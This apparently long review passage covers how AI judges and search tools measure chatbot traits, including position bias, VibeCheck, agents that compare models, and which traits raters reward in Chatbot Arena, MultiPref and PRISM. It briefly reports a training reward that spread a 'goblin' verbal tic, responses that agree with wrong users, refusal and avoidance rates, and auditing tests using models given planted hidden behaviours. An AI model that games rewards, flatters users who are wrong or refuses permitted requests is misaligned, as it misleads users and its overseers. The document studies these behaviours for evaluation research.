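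Replacing the toolkit's one-line rules with fuller definitions would help to test the other explanation, but it may not be enough. In the forum post *Reliability check on my own dataset's annotation layer*, a dataset builder gave several models the same definition of a concrete physical detail and asked which of 100 scenes contained one. Grok found none, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 1, ChatGPT 5.5 found 40 and Claude Fable 5 found 78, while a human volunteer found 9. This is a single informal test, but it shows that judges with the same instructions can set very different thresholds for a trait.

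### The order of the responses

Researchers can measure position bias by swapping the two responses. If a judge has a stable favourite in a pair and picks it with probability *p* each time, its verdicts in the two possible orders will name different winners with probability:

2p(1 − p)

Ordinary inconsistency can't reverse more than half of the verdicts. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the responses were swapped. For the Gemma judge it was 78.8%, about the same as for a judge that ignored the content and picked the first response 88% of the time.

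Both judges used in Feedback Forensics have shown position bias in other studies. *Reliability without Validity* showed judges each pair in both orders and measured how far the first response's share of wins was from one half. The difference was 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.002 for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), 25.3% of verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is smaller than Flash, failed to reverse when the responses were swapped.

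Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse in a test by Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, where it compared summaries of articles. In 908 pairs, its verdict changed with the order. It chose the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first summary both times in just one. To separate position from preference, Zhang and colleagues assume that the judge's preference (*θ*) stays the same when the order changes, while its position bias (*β*) changes sign:

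log-odds of choosing summary A when A comes first = 2θ + 2β

log-odds of choosing summary A when B comes first = 2θ − 2β

Adding the two equations gives the judge's preference, and subtracting them gives its position bias. If the judge sees the pair only with A first, a preference for A looks the same as a preference for whatever comes first. The estimate of *β* for Claude Haiku 4.5 was −2.35, which implies that if two summaries were equally good, the second would win about 99% of the verdicts that weren't ties.

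Haiku may not be this biased when it judges traits, because position bias varies with the task. GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the second response in the same test, but in Yagubyan's experiment its majority vote went to the first response on 21 of 29 questions. The trait scores also limit how large the bias can be, because votes based purely on position pull the score towards zero when the pairs are shuffled. The Claude judge gave GPT-5.1-Chat −0.85 for verbosity, so position can have decided at most about 15% of those votes. Position could have decided many more votes on subtler traits such as empathy.

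### Six judges in both orders

In November 2026, the toolkit's developers released votes from six judges on the 101 pairs from the human study: Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.8 Flash and, for comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each judge voted on each pair twice, with the order of the two responses swapped. A further set of votes includes only the choices that were the same both times.

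The pairs in these votes also have human labels, so researchers can check whether a judge that picks a side more often is detecting real differences. This check would be most useful for conciseness, less useful for politeness and avoidance, which have few human labels, and impossible for empathy and emotion, which the human study left out.

### What would make the scores more trustworthy

The most useful remedy is to use judges from several model families, which is also inexpensive. Findeis and colleagues recommend this for any claim that two families differ on a single trait, because changing the judge typically shifts such a difference by about 0.1. The difference in verbosity between GPT-5.1-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro is large enough to trust despite this shift, but a difference of 0.05 in empathy is not.

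Reporting the judges' scores separately is better than averaging them. Averaging 0.47 and −0.22 would give Gemini 2.5 Pro a politeness score of about 0.13, which suggests that it is slightly more polite than GPT-4o. Neither judge found that, and the average hides their disagreement.

Adding a second judge from the same family is less useful than adding one from a different family. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested judges with misleading cues, such as a claim that most people prefer one answer. It found that a second judge from the same family recovered only part of the accuracy lost to bias, and that the best choice from another family depended on the type of bias. Awuni and colleagues replaced a panel balanced across four families with one in which a judge shared a family with one of the competing models, and 18.5% of outcomes changed.

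Judging every pair in both orders shows how much a judge depends on position, but it doesn't correct the trait score in the way one might expect. Suppose a judge picks the target model's response with probability *a* when it comes first and *b* when it comes second. With shuffled responses and one vote per pair, the expected score is:

(a + b) / 2 − [1 − (a + b) / 2] = a + b − 1

With two independent votes per pair, counting only the choices that match, it is:

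ab − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − 1

Discarding inconsistent votes raises kappa but lowers relevance by the same proportion, so strength becomes less noisy but stays the same on average. Recovering the preference that position bias has diluted requires a statistical model, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues. They also prove that a judge must be free to declare a tie, because forced choices can't distinguish a slight preference from an arbitrary pick. The judges in Feedback Forensics would need new instructions to declare ties.

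Repeated votes from the same judge wouldn't settle disagreements like these. If Gemini 2.5 Flash judged politeness ten times, it would probably still score Gemini 2.5 Pro far higher than the Claude judge does.

In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) estimate how trustworthy a single verdict is by combining three warning signs into a risk score, without using human labels. A verdict is riskier if the panel is nearly split, if a judge's confidence doesn't fit what the other judges' answers predict, or if the answers change when the order or the instructions change. On Chatbot Arena data, the majority verdict of 17 judges was wrong in 34% of all cases, but in only 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk scores. The simpler methods they tested had error rates of 22% to 25% in their own lowest-risk halves.

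An error rate of nearly one in five is still high, and judges trained on similar text can all make the same mistake with confidence. The method also needs the probabilities behind each verdict, which many commercial models don't provide. Dropping the risky verdicts could bias trait scores. Those verdicts may well come from pairs where the two models differ only slightly, and without those pairs the models would look more different than they are. The risk scores would be more useful for deciding which pairs people should read.

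## VibeCheck and other methods that find traits in the data

A better judge improves scores only for traits on the list, and no list can include every trait. Other methods search the responses for differences that nobody has named yet.

### The goblins

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the first clear signs of its models' habit of mentioning goblins appeared in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming at the time, and the company traced the cause only after a bigger increase with GPT-5.4.

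ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting with its own system prompt, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as a response without that setting.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared responses its models had written during training that contained the creature words with responses to the same task that didn't. One of the rewards (scores that a model learns to maximise) was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. This reward was higher for the responses with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets. The method was a kind of paired comparison, with the reward in place of the judge.

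OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. Training on the models' own responses probably helped the habit spread. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4.

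Users and employees noticed all this before any test detected it. A computer can easily count a particular word once somebody suspects it, but the hard part is knowing what to look for.

### How VibeCheck finds and tests a trait

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to find traits in the data. It calls a trait a "vibe" and defines it as an axis along which two texts can differ in a way that people can perceive. Each axis has a description of its low end, such as "formal", and its high end, such as "friendly".

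A VibeCheck run compares two models, usually starting with both models' responses to 20 prompts. GPT-4o reads them in batches of five and lists the differences, typically five to ten per batch. Reading several pairs together should help it identify habits rather than quirks of a single response. The program then groups similar differences, and GPT-4o removes duplicates and cuts the list to about ten.

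Removing duplicates can also remove real distinctions. The instructions to GPT-4o give "Emotional Tone" and "Empathy" as an example of redundant axes, because both measure emotional content. Feedback Forensics treats them as separate traits, and its judge often records a difference in one but not the other. GPT-4o didn't always follow the example, and it kept both axes in one run on writing prompts.

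Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B, then compare the responses on one axis at a time. They see the user's prompt, and they can answer that the axis doesn't apply or that the two responses are about equal. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as 0. The program averages the two judges and rounds the result to a single score for the pair:

ν = 1 if model A's response is higher on the axis, −1 if it is lower, and 0 otherwise

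On a humour axis, if GPT-4o-mini picks model A's response in both orders and Llama-3-70B's choice changes with the order, the average is 0.5, which rounds to 1. One consistent judge therefore determines the score unless the other consistently picks the opposite response.

Dunlap and colleagues want each axis to be well defined, differentiating and aligned with users. An axis is well defined if the judges agree about it. The program calculates Cohen's kappa between the judges and drops any axis below 0.2, which is a low bar. In the main test, an axis for the use of personal pronouns passed with a kappa of 0.32, even though pronouns can be counted. Humour, which sounds much more subjective, had a kappa of 0.62.

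An axis is differentiating if one model is consistently higher on it. The measure is the average score over all pairs:

separability = (sum of ν over all pairs) / (number of pairs)

This is the same formula as strength in Feedback Forensics. The program drops axes that score less than 0.05, whichever model is ahead.

An axis is aligned with users if it helps to predict which response they prefer. For this, the program fits a logistic regression to recorded preferences:

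P(user prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁ν₁ + … + bₖνₖ))

Here ν₁ to νₖ are the pair's scores on the *k* axes, and the regression finds the weights *b* that best fit the recorded choices. A positive weight for humour means that the funnier response tends to win when the two responses are equal on the other axes. A second regression uses the same scores to predict which model wrote which response.

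Dunlap and colleagues asked GPT-4o for differences that would be useful to know about, and they assume that the axes it proposed therefore matter to users. The regression can show afterwards that an axis had little to do with preferences, but VibeCheck still keeps that axis on the list.

After the first round, the program collects the pairs where it guessed the wrong author. It gives GPT-4o these pairs and the current axes, and asks for any axes that are missing. Most runs have three rounds, and new axes hardly improve the guesses after three to five.

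### How well the axes predict authors and preferences

The results describe models from 2024 and earlier. To check the method, Dunlap and colleagues ran VibeCheck on answers by people and by GPT-3.5 that 200 human annotators had already studied. It recovered most of the differences the annotators had reported, including GPT-3.5's greater formality and weaker expression of emotion. It missed that GPT-3.5 stuck more closely to the question and sometimes made up facts. Three of its ten axes described the same difference, that GPT-3.5 wrote longer and more detailed answers.

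The other tests compared models with each other. The table shows how often the axes predicted the author and the preferred response on pairs the program had not used to find those axes. The last column shows how often the more popular side won.

| Models and task | Pairs | Author | Preferred response | More popular side won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all Chatbot Arena prompts | 839 | 80% | 59% | 50% |
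| The same models, science and coding | 347 | 69% | 57% | 56% |
| The same models, writing and chat | 277 | 77% | 62% | 57% |
| Command X against TNLG v2, news summaries | 346 | 71% | 61% | 71% |
| GPT-4o against Llama-405B, maths | 218 | 97% | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-4V against Gemini 1.5 Flash, image captions | 346 | 99% | 89% | 80% |

On Chatbot Arena, Llama's responses were friendlier and funnier than its rivals', with more formatting and much less discussion of ethics. They also used "I", "we" and "you" about three times as often. These differences identified which model wrote a response four times in five, but predicted people's votes only slightly better than chance. No method could predict every vote, because votes are noisy, but these votes probably depended mostly on qualities that the ten axes didn't cover.

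Searching the data did not help with votes either. Dunlap and colleagues also tried ten generic axes, such as conciseness and assertiveness, which GPT-4o had listed without seeing any responses. The generic axes identified the author in 72% of all Chatbot Arena pairs and predicted 61% of votes. VibeCheck was clearly better at identifying authors, but only after three rounds. After one round, it identified just 69%. On votes, the gap between 59% and 61% is too small to mean anything with 839 pairs. (The paper's summary gives VibeCheck's own figure as 61%, but its results table has 60% after one round and 59% after three.)

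The preferences in the last three rows came from AI judges, and two of those results are weaker than they look. In the maths test, where both models had answered every question correctly, the judges preferred GPT-4o's answer 76% of the time, so always guessing GPT-4o would have beaten the regression's 73% accuracy. The axes could be used to identify GPT-4o's answers almost perfectly, so the regression may have learned little more than which model usually won.

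This also makes the weights hard to interpret. Mathematical notation had a positive weight in the maths test, and GPT-4o used more of it. If the judges preferred GPT-4o for another reason, such as clearer explanations, the weight for notation would still have been positive. The Chatbot Arena test is less prone to this problem because the two sides won equally often.

The judge models make mistakes and may be biased. GPT-4o-mini once rated a wrong answer about a parabola as the more accurate one. Llama-3-70B also judged its own responses, and GPT-4o-mini judged GPT-4's, so each may have favored its own model family. Using judges from both families may balance this bias, but the results don't show whether it did.

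### Principles from preferences

*Inverse Constitutional AI* starts from preferences, whereas VibeCheck starts from two models and checks preferences later. It takes a set of preferences and works out a written list of principles, called a constitution, that would reproduce them. Its name refers to Constitutional AI, a way of training a model to follow a constitution.

A language model first proposes principles that might explain individual choices, such as "select the response that gives more practical tips". The program groups the proposals by meaning and keeps one from each group. It then tests how well each remaining principle matches the recorded choices and filters out the poor ones. The aim is to find the constitution *c* that does the following:

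maximise agreement(pₒ, p_M(c)), with |c| ≤ n

Here pₒ stands for the original preferences and p_M(c) for the preferences model *M* gives when it follows the constitution. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match, and *n* is the maximum number of principles.

A useful constitution has to improve a model's agreement with people, because language models can often guess what people prefer without any principles. Suppose a model with a five-principle constitution picks the same response as people in 680 of 1,000 pairs, or 68%. If the same model reaches 67% without the constitution, the principles explain almost none of that agreement.

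Feedback Forensics reuses these steps in its optional search for new traits. The main difference from VibeCheck's search is that the model proposes principles from one pair at a time, so a proposed principle can easily fit that pair and few others.

### Agents that write their own prompts

VibeCheck and Inverse Constitutional AI can find only what appears in responses already collected. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described agents that look for differences between two models by sending them prompts, reading their answers and deciding what to try next. An agent can request up to five samples at a time and has at most ten turns. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and to report no difference if the evidence doesn't support its ideas.

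The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, with different starting prompts, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro select the three most interesting findings. One finding was that Gemini 3 Pro often added emojis when asked for an enthusiastic tone in something like a diary entry or a spoken script, while Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on capitals and exclamation marks. In Feedback Forensics, the same two models have almost identical emoji scores (−0.02 and −0.03 relative to GPT-4o). Both results can be right, because few of the 500 everyday prompts ask for enthusiasm.

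Another finding was that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused to help with weapons or violence, even if nobody had mentioned self-harm. Gemini 3 Pro added them only when the user mentioned self-harm. A third finding, from a different pair of models, is similar to the goblin example. When asked for a story about a brave person in some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always chose a male hero and very often named him Elias Thorne.

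The team's spot checks supported these findings, but a test is more rigorous when the answer is known in advance. Google DeepMind gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction, such as never using the letter "e" when the prompt contained quotation marks. The agent often identified what had changed but was worse at identifying when the change applied. It rarely reported a difference when the two models were identical.

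The team also tested whether the agent needed a second model for comparison. They planted subtle changes in a model, such as making some responses about 10% longer or reversing the usual indentation in Python code, and gave a similar agent access only to the changed model. It almost always did worse than the agent with access to both, since it is hard to tell that a response is 10% longer than usual without seeing the usual one. In one case, it missed the indentation change and reported that the model called nearly every dog and cat Barnaby, which may well be true but wasn't the planted change.

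The agent failed on Gemma-2-9b, a small model that other researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. It reported that the trained model wrote shorter, plainer answers and was less likely to identify itself as an AI, but it never found the assumption about gender. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the trained model, because the training had changed so much else. This is a fair defence of the agent, but real updates also change many things at once. GPT-5.1-Chat was far terser than GPT-5-Chat, and an agent comparing them might report the difference in length and miss a subtler change in how the model treats some users.

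The agent's findings also don't show how often a trait appears in ordinary use. For example, the agent can show that Gemini 3 Flash overuses the name "Elias Thorne" in one kind of story, but not how often an ordinary user will see that name.

### The three tools on the same data

Findeis and colleagues compared Feedback Forensics, VibeCheck and Inverse Constitutional AI directly, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge for all three. The comparison somewhat favours Feedback Forensics, because its developers ran the test and gave VibeCheck one round instead of the usual three.

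They first took 1,000 pairs from MultiPref and ran the two search methods separately on expert and non-expert preferences. VibeCheck returned nine axes for the experts and ten for the non-experts, with no name in both lists. Inverse Constitutional AI tested 400 principles for each group and kept three for the experts and five for the non-experts, again with no name in common.

Some of these differences are only in the wording. VibeCheck listed "Depth of Content" and "Safety Considerations" for the experts, and "Content Depth" and "Safety Awareness" for the non-experts. But "Technical Complexity" appeared only in the experts' list, and "Creativity" only in the non-experts'. The runs used different preferences, so some of the changes may reflect real differences between the groups. Running each tool twice on identical data would show how much of the variation is accidental.

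VibeCheck also compared GPT-5.3-Chat, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-4o in separate runs. It produced 21 axes under 19 names, and no two axes had the same full wording. A researcher could match similar axes by hand, but "Tone" and "Tone and Empathy" may not measure the same thing. The regression weights aren't directly comparable across runs either, because VibeCheck standardises them within each run.

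The search methods found some possible gaps in the list of forty. Inverse Constitutional AI suggested level of detail, and VibeCheck suggested completeness and technical complexity. However, most of the principles that Inverse Constitutional AI proposed applied only to particular pairs, and the judge reproduced people's preferences no better with the constitutions than without them.

Findeis and colleagues then turned off VibeCheck's search and gave it ten traits from Feedback Forensics to measure on the experts' preferences. The two tools' scores had the same sign for eight of the ten. The exceptions were verbosity, which scored 0.23 in Feedback Forensics and about zero in VibeCheck, and conciseness, which scored −0.25 and 0.01. Factual correctness is counted among the eight, but its scores also differed, at 0.20 and 0.00. For each of the other seven traits, the two scores were within 0.1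 of each other.

The tools disagree about length, which is odd because length is the easiest of these traits to check. The wording may be the cause. Feedback Forensics has the judge pick the response that "is more verbose", while VibeCheck needs a description of both ends of the axis. If that description suggested padding and not just length, the judge could reasonably have picked different responses. VibeCheck also discards verdicts that change with the order of the responses, but this is an unlikely cause because it should leave this kind of score the same on average.

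The Feedback Forensics score is probably closer to the truth. When GPT-4o-mini judged verbosity with that toolkit in the study of 101 pairs, it chose the same response as people in 91% of the pairs that both judged to differ. Counting the words in the 1,000 pairs would settle the question with almost no effort.

### New traits or comparable scores

A fixed list of traits lets a researcher compare this year's model with last year's, because the judge applies the same rule to each trait. Methods that search the data for traits don't keep the list constant, but they may find new traits, though the chance can be small for rare quirks. In three rounds, VibeCheck shows GPT-4o about 60 pairs of responses. If a model mentions goblins in one response out of 100, there is a 55% chance that none of its 60 responses mentions them. For a quirk of vocabulary, counting every word in thousands of responses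 from both versions of the model would probably work better than any of these tools.

A fixed list of traits doesn't guarantee comparable scores either. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.24 for verbosity relative to GPT-4o when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, but 0.09 when Gemini 2.5 Flash judged a larger set of prompts. The order of the three models stayed the same, but anyone tracking Claude's score over time could mistake the effect of a new judge or prompt set for a change in the model's verbosity.

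The two approaches work best in sequence. A search can suggest a trait, and a researcher can then write it as a fixed rule and apply it to every model. The researcher should test the trait on different pairs from those used in the search, as VibeCheck does, because some traits in a long list of candidates will fit the original pairs by luck.

Researchers can score old models on new traits in this way, using the models' stored responses. The new rules should go to the judge in a separate call so that they can't affect its votes on the original forty. But stored responses don't help with a trait that appears only on other prompts, like Gemini 3 Pro's emojis in diary entries. To compare old and new models on such a trait, researchers have to collect the older model's answers to those prompts before the company withdraws it.

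## Which traits raters reward in three preference datasets

A profile shows how a model behaves, but developers also want to know whether people like that behaviour. To find out, Findeis and colleagues compared the AI judge's trait votes with people's preferences in three existing datasets.

The formula is the same as for the model profiles, except that a person's preference replaces the rule that always picks the target model. A positive strength means people tended to prefer responses with more of the trait, and a negative strength means they tended to prefer those with less.

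### Who rated what

The Chatbot Arena sample contains 10,000 English conversations from June to August 2024. Visitors to the site wrote the prompts and voted on the responses themselves, so they knew what they wanted from the answers.

MultiPref takes its prompts from earlier collections, including Chatbot Arena and the data Anthropic gathered to train a helpful and harmless assistant, and adds newly generated responses. Two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo judged each of 10,000 response pairs, so the human raters were judging answers to other people's questions.

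PRISM has about 8,000 conversations on controversial and value-laden topics, rated by a demographically diverse group. It also records details about each rater, which the other two datasets mostly lack.

Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the trait votes for all three datasets. The table gives the strength of four traits, with kappa in parentheses. The MultiPref figures combine the expert and non-expert votes.

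| Trait | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.02 (0.07) | 0.10 (0.45) | 0.10 (0.27) |
| Emotion | 0.02 (0.15) | 0.04 (0.44) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| Avoidance | −0.07 (−0.66) | 0.00 (−0.02) | −0.06 (−0.18) |
| Conciseness | −0.09 (−0.20) | −0.29 (−0.44) | −0.23 (−0.29) |

In MultiPref, the kappa of 0.45 for empathy means that raters chose the more empathetic response in about 72% of the pairs where the judge saw a difference. The figure was 64% in PRISM and only 54% in Chatbot Arena, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Politeness and friendliness followed the same pattern. MultiPref's raters chose the friendlier response about 71% of the time, compared with 53% for Chatbot Arena's users.

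Perhaps people care less about warmth when they need the answer. Someone who wants a working spreadsheet formula can test it, while an outside rater has less at stake and may give more weight to tone. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so this is only a guess.

The avoidance scores for Chatbot Arena and PRISM are nearly equal but have different causes. Chatbot Arena users seldom saw two responses that differed in avoidance, but when they did, they chose the less avoidant one 83% of the time. In PRISM, such differences were almost three times as common, and raters chose the less avoidant response only 59% of the time. One reason may be that some people find evasive answers to disputed political questions tactful.

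Raters in all three datasets tended to prefer the more verbose response, choosing it 58% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 64% in PRISM and 68% in MultiPref. They also tended to reject the more concise response, but the judge often misses differences in conciseness. Verbosity gives a better comparison because the judge identified one response as more verbose in about 95% of pairs.

Emotion had little overall effect on any of the preferences, partly because the judge rarely detected a difference in it. Its measured strength might have been larger with Claude Haiku 4.5, which was the more sensitive judge of emotion in the ten-model test but did not judge these datasets.

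### Experts, non-experts and an AI rater

MultiPref makes it possible to compare different kinds of raters on the same responses. Findeis and colleagues split the human votes into two sets from experts and two from non-experts, each covering all 10,000 pairs. These are the five traits on which the raters differed most:

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
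| Structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Conciseness | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |
| Bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |

All the raters' preferences on verbosity ran in the same direction, with experts' the weakest and the AI's the strongest. The two sets of votes from each kind of rater never differed by more than 0.02, so the gap between experts and non-experts is unlikely to be due to chance. In a smaller test with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that gap was wider (0.23 for experts and 0.35 for non-experts).

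The differences between these raters are still modest. Judging by the main scores, experts chose the more verbose response about 66% of the time, non-experts 69% and GPT-4-Turbo 70%. Replacing human raters with GPT-4-Turbo would slightly strengthen the existing preference for long, formatted answers.

Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI raters may follow simpler rules of thumb, which the measured traits capture more easily. An expert who spots a mistake in a long, tidy answer will reject it for a reason unrelated to its length. The scores would also be lower if experts voted less consistently. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences may also be easier for an AI judge to match because both models respond to the same features of a text.

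### Harm, refusals and offensive language

Chatbot Arena users and MultiPref raters had opposite preferences about harm. The next table gives kappa for several traits and, in parentheses, the share of pairs in which the judge picked one of the two responses.

| Trait | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less harmful information | −0.33 (6%) | 0.33 (6%) | 0.37 (12%) |
| Ethical considerations | −0.02 (19%) | 0.31 (27%) | 0.27 (48%) |
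| Refusing to answer | −0.75 (7%) | 0.18 (5%) | −0.33 (16%) |
| Offensiveness | 0.74 (1%) | −0.70 (1%) | −0.43 (2%) |
| Agreeing even when the user is wrong | 0.29 (5%) | −0.36 (2%) | −0.08 (5%) |

When one response contained less harmful information, Chatbot Arena users rejected it about two times out of three. MultiPref raters chose it two times out of three, and PRISM raters slightly more often. Such pairs are uncommon, so the strengths are small (−0.02 for Chatbot Arena, 0.02 for MultiPref and 0.05 for PRISM), but Chatbot Arena clearly differs in direction from the other two.

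These figures measure perceived harm, based on Gemini's labels of which response was less harmful. The human study of 101 pairs did not check this trait, and nobody tested whether the information would have helped anyone do damage.

The prompts could cause much of the difference. People who type a risky request into Chatbot Arena presumably want an answer, and a refusal is usually the less harmful response. The site's users chose the refusal only about one time in eight, so their apparent taste for harmful information could come from a dislike of refusals. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* gives refusals as one reason Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost battles to GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model.

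Some MultiPref prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data, where refusing may well be the right response. About 59% of the time, MultiPref's raters chose the response that refused. They had not made the requests themselves, so they lost nothing when a response refused.

PRISM's raters disliked refusals but still preferred less harmful responses. They seem to have wanted sensitive questions to be answered responsibly.

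The instructions to raters could also matter. MultiPref has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and raters who have to consider harm probably give it some weight in their overall preference. Chatbot Arena users only choose the better answer.

Findeis and colleagues did not analyse MultiPref's helpfulness and harmlessness labels by trait. Doing so would take little work, because their trait votes are public and can be compared with any set of labels. If raters favoured ethical considerations when judging harmlessness but not when judging helpfulness, the question they were answering would explain part of the result. Researchers could also look only at the MultiPref prompts from Chatbot Arena. If outside raters preferred the less harmful responses to those prompts too, the prompts alone could not explain the difference.

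The same contrast appears when a response agrees with a user who is wrong. Chatbot Arena users chose the agreeing response about 64% of the time, while MultiPref raters chose it only 32% of the time. Unlike these outside raters, users have their own beliefs to defend. This trait is hard for the judge to identify, however, because its input may not include the user's message.

A developer who trained a model on Chatbot Arena votes alone would thus reward the more harmful answer in most pairs where the judge saw a difference in harm. Raters can also like a warm answer without noticing a mistake in it, so researchers have measured the harm from warmth separately.

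### What length alone could produce

A positive score for empathy may reflect a preference for longer replies rather than for empathy itself. Empathetic replies are often longer because acknowledging someone's feelings takes a sentence or two.

Suppose raters ignore empathy and choose the longer response 70% of the time, and suppose the more empathetic response is the longer one in 80 of 100 pairs. Raters will then choose the more empathetic response in 56 of those 80 pairs (70%) and in 6 of the other 20 (30%). That is 62 of the 100 pairs, a kappa of 0.24, even though empathy had no effect on their choices.

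In general, if length is the only cause and matters equally in every pair, then:

κ(empathy, preference) = κ(length, preference) × κ(empathy, length)

In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Kappa is at most 1, so under these assumptions the kappa for empathy cannot be larger than the kappa for length.

This gives a rough check of whether length explains the preference for empathy in the three datasets, using verbosity as a proxy for length. In Chatbot Arena, the kappa for empathy is 0.07 and the kappa for verbosity is 0.16, so length could easily explain the whole preference. In PRISM both are 0.27, so length could explain all of it only if the more empathetic response were always the longer one. In MultiPref, the kappa is 0.45 for empathy and only 0.35 for verbosity, which suggests that something besides length contributed. The check isn't conclusive, because length may matter more than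 usual in the pairs that differ in empathy.

That other factor may not be empathy. In MultiPref, the kappas for empathy, emotion, enthusiasm, friendliness, politeness and compliments all lie between 0.41 and 0.47. Raters may have liked one general quality that the judge recorded as six separate traits. Or the best models in the dataset may also have been the warmest, in which case raters could have chosen them for their better answers.

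People may choose a longer answer because it includes a needed step or a useful example, rather than for its length. The negative scores for conciseness therefore don't show that people would reject a shorter version of the same answer. To find out, researchers would have to shorten some answers without removing anything important and see which version people choose. They could test empathy the same way, by adding sympathy without changing the advice or the length.

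### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's operators faced this problem in their own ranking. In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini ranked level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which surprised many people. *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, tried to separate style from substance by adding measures of style to the site's Bradley-Terry model.

To the usual gap between the two models' scores, *a* and *b*, style control adds a term for each measured difference in style:

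P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + … + γₖzₖ))

Each *z* is a difference between the two responses, such as in length, and each *γ* is a weight that applies to all models. The method fits the scores and weights together. If longer answers win more often whichever models write them, the weight for length accounts for this advantage and the models' scores exclude it. Because each model has its own score, the method also deals with the problem that the best models may share a style.

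LMSYS divides each difference by the total for the two responses:

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

This makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by about 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although both gaps are 20 tokens. A further step puts all the features on a common scale so that their weights can be compared.

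| Feature | Weight with all four features | Weight with formatting only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.056 |

Length mattered far more than formatting. If two models are equally good, a one-unit advantage in length raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, while a one-unit advantage in lists raises it to just under 51%. The two columns also show that length confounds the effect of lists, whose weight is fairly large when the model omits length but falls by almost three quarters when length is added. Answers with lists are often long, and most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for length.

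When the ranking controlled for all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first. Formatting seems to have lowered Claude 3 Opus's rank more than length did, since controlling for formatting alone raised it eight places and controlling for length alone raised it two.

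The correction covers only the four features the operators chose to count. Refusal is not one of them, though LMSYS mentions words associated with refusal as a possible addition. LMSYS also points out that its analysis is observational. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering a difficult question, the answer becomes longer and may also become more accurate. Style control could then lower the model's score by attributing the effect of accuracy to length.

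### Adding sentiment

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to tone. LMArena counted the emojis in each response and had Gemini 2.0 Flash label the chatbot's tone from "very negative" to "very positive". Gemini labelled each conversation separately, whereas Feedback Forensics compares the two responses.

A very positive tone had a weight of 0.029, a positive tone 0.015, a neutral tone −0.026, and a negative tone −0.043. Emojis made almost no difference (−0.004). Length had the largest weight, at 0.238. Leaving out length and formatting raised the weight for a very positive tone to 0.042, so part of that higher weight came from the longer, more heavily formatted answers that tend to have this tone.

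Controlling for sentiment as well as style lowered Grok-3 and the arena version of Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The simple win rates make the effects look larger than the weights do. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These percentages aren't adjusted for length, formatting or which models wrote the responses, so the 64% is compatible with the weak preference for emotion that Findeis and colleagues found in the site's earlier votes.

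Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%. Arena, as the site is now called, suggests that some users ask to be insulted, for example with "Roast me", and reward a chatbot that does it. It concludes that people generally prefer emotional expression to a dry, factual tone.

That conclusion may go too far, because the labels seem to mix tone with content. The operators' example of a very negative response answers a question about when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge. The chatbot replies that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. The reply is blunt but correct, and a user might prefer it to a politer answer because it is correct. The example of a neutral response is a failed attempt at a word puzzle, so if a user voted against it, its tone is unlikely to be the reason.

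### The ranking method in 2026

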